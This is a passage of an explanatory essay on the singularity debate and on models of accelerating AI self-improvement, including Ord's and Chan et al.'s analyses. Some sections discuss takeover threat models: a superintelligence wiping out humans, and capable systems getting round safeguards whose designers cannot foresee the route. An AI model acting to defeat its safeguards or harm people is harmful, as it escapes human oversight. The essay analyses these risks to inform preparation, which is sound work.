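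On 7 September Hanson granted that the milder wording was hard to object to, and said the real dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can hardly imagine, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Yudkowsky similarly argued, from the other side, that anyone who accepts such a change over a million years already thinks it possible, and merely expects it to come at a comfortable speed. If both are right, how much people can foresee depends partly on the pace, because in a slow transition they can correct their forecasts as they go.

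In his first post to the open discussion, on 16 September, Vinge repeated that superhuman intelligence was plausible and would make progress harder to understand, and said that this left the form of the later world completely open. He did not address the question of timing. He divided the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. If he had to bet, he thought a very hard takeoff among finely distributed computer systems was most likely, followed by no singularity because people never learned to manage complex software.

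Hanson gave up on a focused debate, replying "O.K. Uncle" (an American way of admitting defeat), but he conceded nothing about prediction. He had concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhumans would bring big changes, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about when and how fast this would happen.

In his second post, on 19 September, Vinge responded to the suggestion that a singularity is really a horizon, which moves back as the observer advances. He agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way, but he still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which is too great a change to describe as the embryo simply moving along. Even if the horizon recedes for enhanced minds, that is little help to a parliament of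 ordinary people trying to predict what comes next.

### Insects, companies and motives

The programmer Hal Finney argued that people might correctly predict a few simple things about posthumans that matter to human lives. He was responding to a popular comparison, that people would understand posthumans no better than insects understand people. Finney pointed out that insects cope with humans quite well. A butterfly's instincts include a crude model of the world in which large animals are dangerous, which is correct about people who try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive around humans without understanding anything about them.

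The comparison offers limited comfort because insects acquired their instincts over many generations in which those with worse instincts died, and people facing a single transition would have no such series of trials. Even a butterfly that reliably avoids people cannot know that they are about to plough up its meadow.

Sullivan thought that superhuman intelligence already existed in companies and markets. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, Sullivan noted, yet firms design and build them, and a chief executive's decisions draw on more information processing than any one mind could do. We can predict a good deal about firms, for example that most will try to cut their costs. But firms are predictable largely because they are made of people and work at roughly human speed, and neither need be true of a superhuman machine.

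In *Re: Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, Yudkowsky (1998) thought that the outcome for humans depended on a few facts about a superintelligence's motives: whether it would still need to use matter and energy efficiently, whether it would value humans, and, if it did, whether it would upgrade them by force. If it needed the matter and did not value humans, everyone would die. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, and that they changed monthly, so he could describe the main outcomes but not say which was likely. Knowing the possible outcomes is still useful to a planner, because it shows which facts are most worth finding out or influencing.

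### Predicting a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky later made the weak form more exact in the Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty*, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players than the program, so they could not have predicted its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

It is much easier to predict that a far stronger chess program will win than to predict its moves. As a rough example, suppose a club player rated 1,500 watches a program rated 3,500 play someone else rated 1,500. If the watcher has a 40 per cent chance of guessing each of the program's moves, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in eight thousand trillion. The program's win, however, is almost certain. On the standard Elo scale, every 400 points of rating advantage multiplies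 the expected ratio of the players' scores by ten, so a 2,000-point advantage makes the ratio about 100,000 to one, if the formula holds over so large a gap. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, making the program stronger increases both confidence about the result and uncertainty about its next move.

If a system has a known goal and is much more capable than anything opposing it, it will probably reach the goal, even if nobody can predict how. A safeguard is therefore weak if the only evidence for it is that its designers can't think of a way around it.

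However, someone watching a chess program knows things that a planner may not. The programmers chose Deep Blue's goal, the rules define winning, and the program can act only on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do in the game but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody can be as sure of the limits of a system that controls other computers or hires people. The inference also fails when both players are superhuman programs, because the watcher can't tell from that alone which will win. And even a watcher who is certain that White will win doesn't know how long the game will last or which pieces will remain. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI will achieve its goal can't infer from that what will happen to their job or their country's courts.

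### Planning by scenario

In notes for a February 2007 talk at the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years, Vinge wrote that a Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. He considered a Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But if it never came, planning more than fifty years ahead could be very valuable, so he asked what a future without one would be like.

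His scenarios start from an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software for a superhuman mind. He then described three possible continuations:

- In "A Return to MADness", states go back to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. Environmental stress makes war more likely. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrow an escape the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when tens of thousands of weapons might have been used within days.
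- "The Golden Age" is the hopeful one. Population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and longer healthy lives give people a personal reason to care about the distant future.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers. Vinge feared that this was much more plausible than the Golden Age, but he admitted that nobody knows how deep the falls would be or how long recovery would take.

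In his 2005 USENIX talk, Vinge offered these scenarios to help people prepare, not as forecasts. He admitted that scenarios cannot cover every surprise, but he thought that considering several extremes left people more flexible than planning for only one. Each scenario also has symptoms to watch for, so people can tell which one they are in and take opportunities or perhaps prevent the worst. In his 1998 replies, Vinge had suggested one way to find the symptoms, by imagining that it is 2050, no singularity has happened, and you must explain why this was obvious all along.

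That exercise had already led Vinge to the sign he repeated in 2003, the spread of biological methods in very large computer systems. In 1998 he guessed that it might appear in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests in about 2012. People could use the sign to decide which developments to watch, but it has not yet shown that he was right about what follows.

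When broad experience was available, Vinge preferred it to scenarios. Doctors can advise on diet because long studies have followed thousands of people, but humanity has only one civilisation to observe. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which could survive a disaster here and learn from one another's histories. That might help over centuries, but it would not help a government that has to prepare for superhuman AI within a decade or two.

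Given all this, the strong form of the prediction claim does not hold up. Vinge supported it mainly with intuition and comparisons to dogs and goldfish, and he declined to insist on it when Hanson challenged him. The weak form is still sound, and it follows almost by logic alone for any task at which a machine is far better than people. Planning for a world with such machines is therefore worthwhile, provided that the plan doesn't depend on guessing their particular moves and relies instead on what people can find out or decide beforehand, above all the machines' goals, how many rivals they have and how quickly they improve.

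## The case that self-improving machines will meet limits

How quickly machines improve depends partly on whether it becomes easier or harder for each generation to build the next, a question that Good and Vinge barely addressed. Most of the critics below accept that machines may become very capable but doubt that they would then improve themselves faster and faster.

A critic may deny that anyone will build superhuman machines, accept that they will be built but deny that runaway self-improvement would follow, or deny only that it could continue forever. The last objection does not address Vinge's worry about whether society can adapt, because machines of finite ability could still overwhelm a society.

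### What a critic has to deny

In 2010 Chalmers set out Good's reasoning in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using an ability they have.

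His timescales are much looser than Vinge's. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect the transition to take decades.

Chalmers supports the first step partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. The step to AI+ requires an *extendible* method, meaning one that people can easily improve. Most computer programs and learning algorithms are extendible. Sexual reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't get greater intelligence by doing it better. Copying a brain into software may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy wouldn't be more intelligent.

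The step to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the machines are a hundred times better after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than they were at the start.

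The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Chalmers also restates the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version requires only some ability that compounds, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it.

He groups the possible failures by where they occur:

- *Structural* obstacles stop any ability from compounding. People may already be near the top of what is possible, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains may shrink.
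- *Correlation* obstacles arise if the ability that compounds doesn't bring the important ones with it. Machines might become superb programmers and be no better at science or at making peace.
- *Manifestation* obstacles are the defeaters. A war or a shortage of energy could halt the work, governments could forbid it, or the machines could decline to build their successors, as Good feared in 1962.

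Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but that a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was most likely to stop one. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would develop self-improving machines first.

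### Whether the gains keep compounding

When Chalmers replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) focuses on it. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

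Intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Many advocates of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume growth faster than exponential. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers sustained growth of this kind so unusual that people should think it unlikely without strong evidence.

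Chalmers's main example in support of the proportionality thesis was Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both replies are convincing, and they leave the thesis as a plausible guess.

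Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) describes an extreme case in which each generation improves by only half as much as the one before. A machine could then improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

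The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published very similar objections a year before Walsh, and later replied to both his own and Walsh's. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on eventually exceeds any number, but it takes 83 terms to pass 5 and 12,367 terms to pass 10. If machines improved in this way once a month, their ability would have no ceiling, but it would take about a thousand years to reach ten times its original level, which is too slow for a runaway.

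Thorstad's case is strongest against a very large intelligence explosion. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". That much progress may be enough to justify Vinge's worry about adaptation. A parliament could fall badly behind machines that were a few times more productive than human engineers, long before any machine resembled AI++.

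### Faster dogs and better learners

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, also argues against Vinge using Vinge's own example of a fast-thinking dog. Vinge used the dog to distinguish speed from a higher kind of mind, while Walsh uses it to argue that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. In 2016 Walsh did expect superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but he thinks people might have to program much of the machines' ability "painfully" themselves, without runaway self-improvement.

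Yampolskiy answers that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, and that nobody can know without testing a simulated dog. A better reply is that speed mostly helps a mind do more of what it can already do, so a faster engineer would produce more engineering but a faster dog would still produce none. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly notes that brain emulation undermines the dog argument, because the accelerated mind would be human. Walsh's dog therefore counts against predicting superhuman machines from faster chips alone, but not against weak superhumanity, which starts from a human-like mind.

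Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. He sees it as one region on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice, and he expects AI to teach people that they are nothing special. But the human level could matter because people currently do the research that improves AI, so a machine that can do their jobs adds to the workforce. The relevant threshold is the ability of an AI researcher, and Chalmers notes that the process could in principle begin with a machine far below human level overall. Walsh's point makes it harder to say at what level of intelligence a runaway would start, without making one less likely.

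Walsh argues that being good at a task differs from being good at *improving* at tasks. A program that learns to recognise speech does not thereby invent a better way for programs to learn. Similarly, people can learn to play the piano but struggle to become better learners in general, and average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century. Yampolskiy called this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections.

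Walsh's evidence included the claim that deep-learning algorithms "have not improved themselves", which is now out of date. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do part of the calculation used in training Gemini, cutting Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. Walsh had in mind programs that could recognise speech or label pictures, but by 2026 AI systems were also writing much of the software at the companies that develop them, which is part of the work of building their successors. His distinction is still useful, because a 1 per cent saving doesn't show that the next saving will be as large.

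### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near, in response to Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they held that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that scientists could get the software in three ways: by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

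Their main reason was a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. A biologist who wants to explain memory, for example, must explain how connections between neurons change, then the chemistry behind those changes, and then how thousands of types of molecule interact. Progress therefore slows, even if the tools keep getting better.

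Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen and Greaves that engineers can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had already argued that even a good scan is not enough, because a working model also requires knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. They have been right so far, since nobody has run a copy of a human brain.

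Allen and Greaves were wrong about building AI from scratch. Developers now train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, with no detailed theory of human thought and only a limited understanding of how the finished networks work. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Allen and Greaves's judgement that AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially depended heavily on how weak the systems of 2011 were.

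The complexity brake may still exist. Walsh uses a more general version, in which the problems that must be solved to raise intelligence get harder at a faster rate than the machines improve. AI Impacts complains that the original argument is too qualitative to test, because slow progress towards a distant goal doesn't show that researchers will miss a particular date. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but expected it to take a very long time. Their objection concerns timing, so if they were right, society would only have longer to prepare.

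### Bottlenecks and surroundings

A process with many parts can't go faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose a company takes ten months to develop a new AI system, and machines learn to do nine months of that work instantly. The rest still takes a month, so development becomes only ten times faster, however clever the machines are. Thorstad expects many such bottlenecks. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and he finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

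This is a good objection to Vinge's transition within hours. It is less reassuring about slower transitions, because progress at ten times the current rate would still fit a decade's worth into each year. Machines could also work around a bottleneck, for example by finding software improvements that run on existing chips.

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet made the broader objection that a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, let alone do science. Most of what a modern person can do comes from language, books, tools and other people, so Chollet thought that civilisation improves itself and that no single brain could do so alone. He saw science as an existing example of recursive self-improvement, in which people put in exponentially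 more effort and get roughly steady progress.

If Chollet is right, a brilliant program cut off from the world would not set off an intelligence explosion. But developers train AI systems on a large part of what civilisation has written down, connect them to the internet and run many copies that can divide up the work. Thorstad doubts that access to all this writing would help much, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and that knowledge "has only taken us so far". No person has read more than a tiny fraction of it, though, so a machine that could draw on all of it might find connections that people have missed. It would still need laboratories to test many of them, and Chollet's objection is then only about this physical bottleneck.

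Chollet later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test it. By 2026 the best AI systems solved nearly all the puzzles in the original version, which undermines any claim that such systems can only repeat what they have memorised. The result does little to weaken his 2017 argument, which was about the limits on any mind rather than the weakness of existing ones.

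### Physical limits and S-curves

Thorstad uses Moore's law to show how physical limits slow growth. As engineers packed more transistors onto a chip, chips became harder to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors approached the size of atoms. He expects any route to better AI to run into similar problems eventually.

Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, but they may still allow machines far more intelligent than people. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just below those limits. A neuron, for example, fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles. Walsh replies that there is just as little reason to assume the limits are far above the human level, and that intelligence may have limits nobody has discovered yet.

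Walsh also points to limits in mathematics. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve every case. Others require too much work as they get larger. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. But these limits apply to people too, and they haven't stopped some people from being far better at research than others. Walsh acknowledges that engineers usually settle for a good approximate answer.

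Thorstad also objects that better hardware adds surprisingly little intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

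Some of that contrast comes from the choice of scale. Because chess ratings are logarithmic, the same record can be linear in rating points and exponential in the expected ratio of scores against a fixed opponent. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better, because forecast range is measured in days, a linear scale, and useful forecasts have gained only about one day of range per decade. Vinge described this pattern in his half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", and it counts against predicting a runaway from progress in chips alone.

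The most general objection, from the forecaster Theodore Modis, is that growth that looks exponential is often the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply, then slows and levels off. Thorstad, who cites Modis, gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

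It is hard to tell early on where an S-curve will level off. In the table, three quantities start at 1 and at first double almost every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | about 31,700 | about 32,800 |
| 20 | 999 | about 512,000 | about 1,050,000 |

At year 5 the first two quantities differ by about 3 per cent, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. Real measurements are never exact enough to tell them apart. Technologies also replace one another, so one curve can flatten while the larger trend continues, as happened with processor clock speeds. Modis is right that AI progress will level off, but it could do so below the human level or far above it.

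### A plateau above human level

If progress stopped when machines were no more intelligent than the best human engineers but worked ten times as fast, there would be no intelligence explosion, and every critic here could claim to have been right. But if a regulator needed five years to study a new technology and write rules for it, those rules would take effect out of date by the equivalent of fifty years at the old pace, rather than five. Chalmers makes the same point more generally, arguing that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

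For adaptation, the time machines take to reach a plateau can matter more than how high it is. A bottleneck slows improvement throughout, and Thorstad notes that slower improvement gives people more time to learn about the machines and react. A limit far above human ability doesn't give people that time if machines reach it within two years. But when improvement is slow, a government that starts preparing too early may waste its effort. Thorstad's example is that safety methods designed for the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to today's neural networks.

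## The mathematics of accelerating self-improvement

A government that wants to prepare neither too early nor too late needs some idea of whether self-improvement will speed up or die out. Researchers who model this usually start from one equation, which relates how fast an AI system's ability grows to how much ability it already has:

dA/dt = k A^p

Here *A* is the ability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and A^p is *A* raised to the power *p*. The exponent *p* gives the strength of the feedback, because doubling *A* multiplies the rate of growth by 2^p. This factor is about 1.4 if *p* is 0.5, 2 if *p* is 1, and 4 if *p* is 2.

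### When growth speeds up

The solution depends on whether *p* is below, at or above 1. In these formulas, A₀ is the starting value and *t* is time.

- If *p* is below 1, then A = (A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt)^(1/(1−p)). Ability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When *p* is 0, ability rises in a straight line, and when *p* is 0.5, it eventually rises with the square of time.
- If *p* is exactly 1, then A = A₀ e^(kt). This is exponential growth.
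- If *p* is above 1, the formula for *p* below 1 still holds, but (1−p)kt is now negative. The sum in the outer brackets shrinks to zero, and *A* becomes infinite, at time 1/((p−1) k A₀^(p−1)).

The term k A₀^(p−1) in the blow-up time is the initial percentage growth rate of ability. If that rate is 10 per cent a year, ability becomes infinite after 10 years when *p* is 2 and after 100 years when *p* is 1.1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time halves at every step when *p* is 2 but shortens by only 7 per cent when *p* is 1.1.

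### Replacing researchers with software

To estimate *p*, researchers need to know what it consists of. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that several authors have since applied to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate one another's work and have trouble coordinating.

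The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the percentage growth rate halves every time the technology doubles. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate only because the industry kept hiring. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the same pattern in agriculture and drug development.

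AI could change this because software can be the workforce. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains the step, which recent economic models share. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the computing power available for research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

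dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the original equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when the larger workforce speeds up research more than the harder problems slow it down.

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers grows while their intelligence stays the same, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound, since the same workforce could choose to work on making AI more intelligent instead.

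Ord writes *r* for the exponent *p*, while most other authors write *r* for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. For technology to grow at a steady rate, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so in the long run each doubling of research effort multiplies *A* by 2^(λ/β). Both *p* and λ/β cross 1 when λ equals β, so either is enough to determine *whether* progress accelerates.

The exponent, not the ratio of λ to β, determines how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3 in one field, and λ is 2 and β is 1 in another. The ratio is 2 in both, but each doubling takes 81 per cent as long as the last in the first field and 50 per cent as long in the second. If the first doubling took a year, the equation would reach infinity after about five years in the first field and two in the second.

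### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Raising *A* to a power is only one way to describe feedback. Under a power law, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. But growth whose doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 3⅓ and so on is also faster than exponential, and it never reaches one. Ord explains which equations produce this kind of growth. To check any other formula, one adds up the time *A* takes to grow by each small step from its starting value to infinity, and there is a singularity if the total is finite.

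His example is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so *A* outgrows every exponential, yet it is finite at every date. Log A itself grows exponentially, which makes *A* the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, *A* is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

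Growth could take this form if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learned from one another's work. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", did not expect a mathematical one. According to Ord, he preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Hans Moravec because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the range of formulas between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that diminishing returns could easily push progress out of it.

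### How long each round takes

The range becomes much wider if improvement comes in steps. In an equation such as dA/dt = k A^p, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company trains a system, uses it to develop the successor, and waits for the result, so each round has a generation time.

If generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* can't become infinite, however large the gains are. Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total and *A* to grow without bound.

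The size of the gains hardly matters, as two of his examples show. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the times 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the other, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. These times add up to about 100 years, so there is a singularity.

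The table shows a case closer to what a company might see, in which every round doubles *A*. In the "no minimum" column, the rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, which adds up to 24 months. In the next column, they halve in the same way until they reach 3 months, then stay at that length.

| Month | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Always 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
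| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | no finite value | 16 | 4 |
| 36 | | 256 | 8 |
| 48 | | 4,096 | 16 |

The three-month minimum prevents the singularity, but *A* still grows 16-fold a year, or 256-fold in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law. The length of the minimum therefore matters much more for adaptation than whether the curve has a singularity.

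Each round of self-improvement seems very likely to have some minimum length. Rounds that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software tools around a model, to decades, for inventing a new way to print chips. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of a system's ability, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an already trained model or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far that can go.

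Ord therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. Progress would start out exponential at the speed of human researchers. The growth rate would then rise as automation shortened the rounds. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would be exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it would level off in an S-curve.

Even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. Suppose an AI system's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30, and so on. It would grow about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite, even if the pattern continued. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on how the rate of progress changes as ability increases, including at levels not yet reached, and a few months of measurements can't establish that.

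The choice of measure can also produce a singularity that means very little. A machine that makes one mistake in 100 tasks can do about 100 tasks between mistakes, and one that makes one in 10,000 can do about 10,000. If the second machine stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, even though its score has only risen from 99.99 to 100 per cent. Ord thinks this applies to time horizons, the widely used measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on one type of task, but another system could still be much more intelligent.

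### Estimates of the returns to research

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought argued, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The most cited numbers come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling to measure research effort, and compared it with how quickly each field's software became more efficient. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

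The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which are consistent with both a runaway and a process that dies out.

Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, used these estimates to work out how quickly progress might speed up. They averaged the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *p* is 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements are reducing the computing power needed for training. After about nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

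The same figures would give infinite efficiency at around 19 months, only two months later. That is a reason to distrust the last part of the curve, but it doesn't show where the equation stops being realistic.

Another weakness is that λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is about right even if the separate values are not. However, the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and β were lowered to keep the ratio the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

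Better data could move *r* in either direction. Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields, such as the technique first developed for recognising images that today's language models depend on. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly figures. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make it too low.

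Even if *r* were below 1, full automation could cause a large jump before progress faded. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, each day. On one set of AI research tasks, systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the daily total is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, and they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones. If λ were 0.5, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 32 times as fast at first, if it had everything else it needed.

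### Whether computing power limits research

A self-improving AI might lack computing power for experiments. Most ideas for improving AI fail, and researchers usually find out which ones work by training models. If the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips stays the same, they may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill include a simple correction for this. From OpenAI's spending, they estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, since 2 to the power of one-third is about 1.26. The effective value of *r* falls to a third, which lowers the estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At those values, a runaway driven by software alone would die out.

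The correction assumes that labour can always make up for missing computing power to some degree. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough researchers can largely do without more chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of research, and adding researchers only brings research closer to that limit.

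Limited compute may cap how much software progress can speed up, but the cap can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would not be an explosion, but each month would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before.

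In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of the two as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a company shifts heavily toward whichever gets cheaper, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

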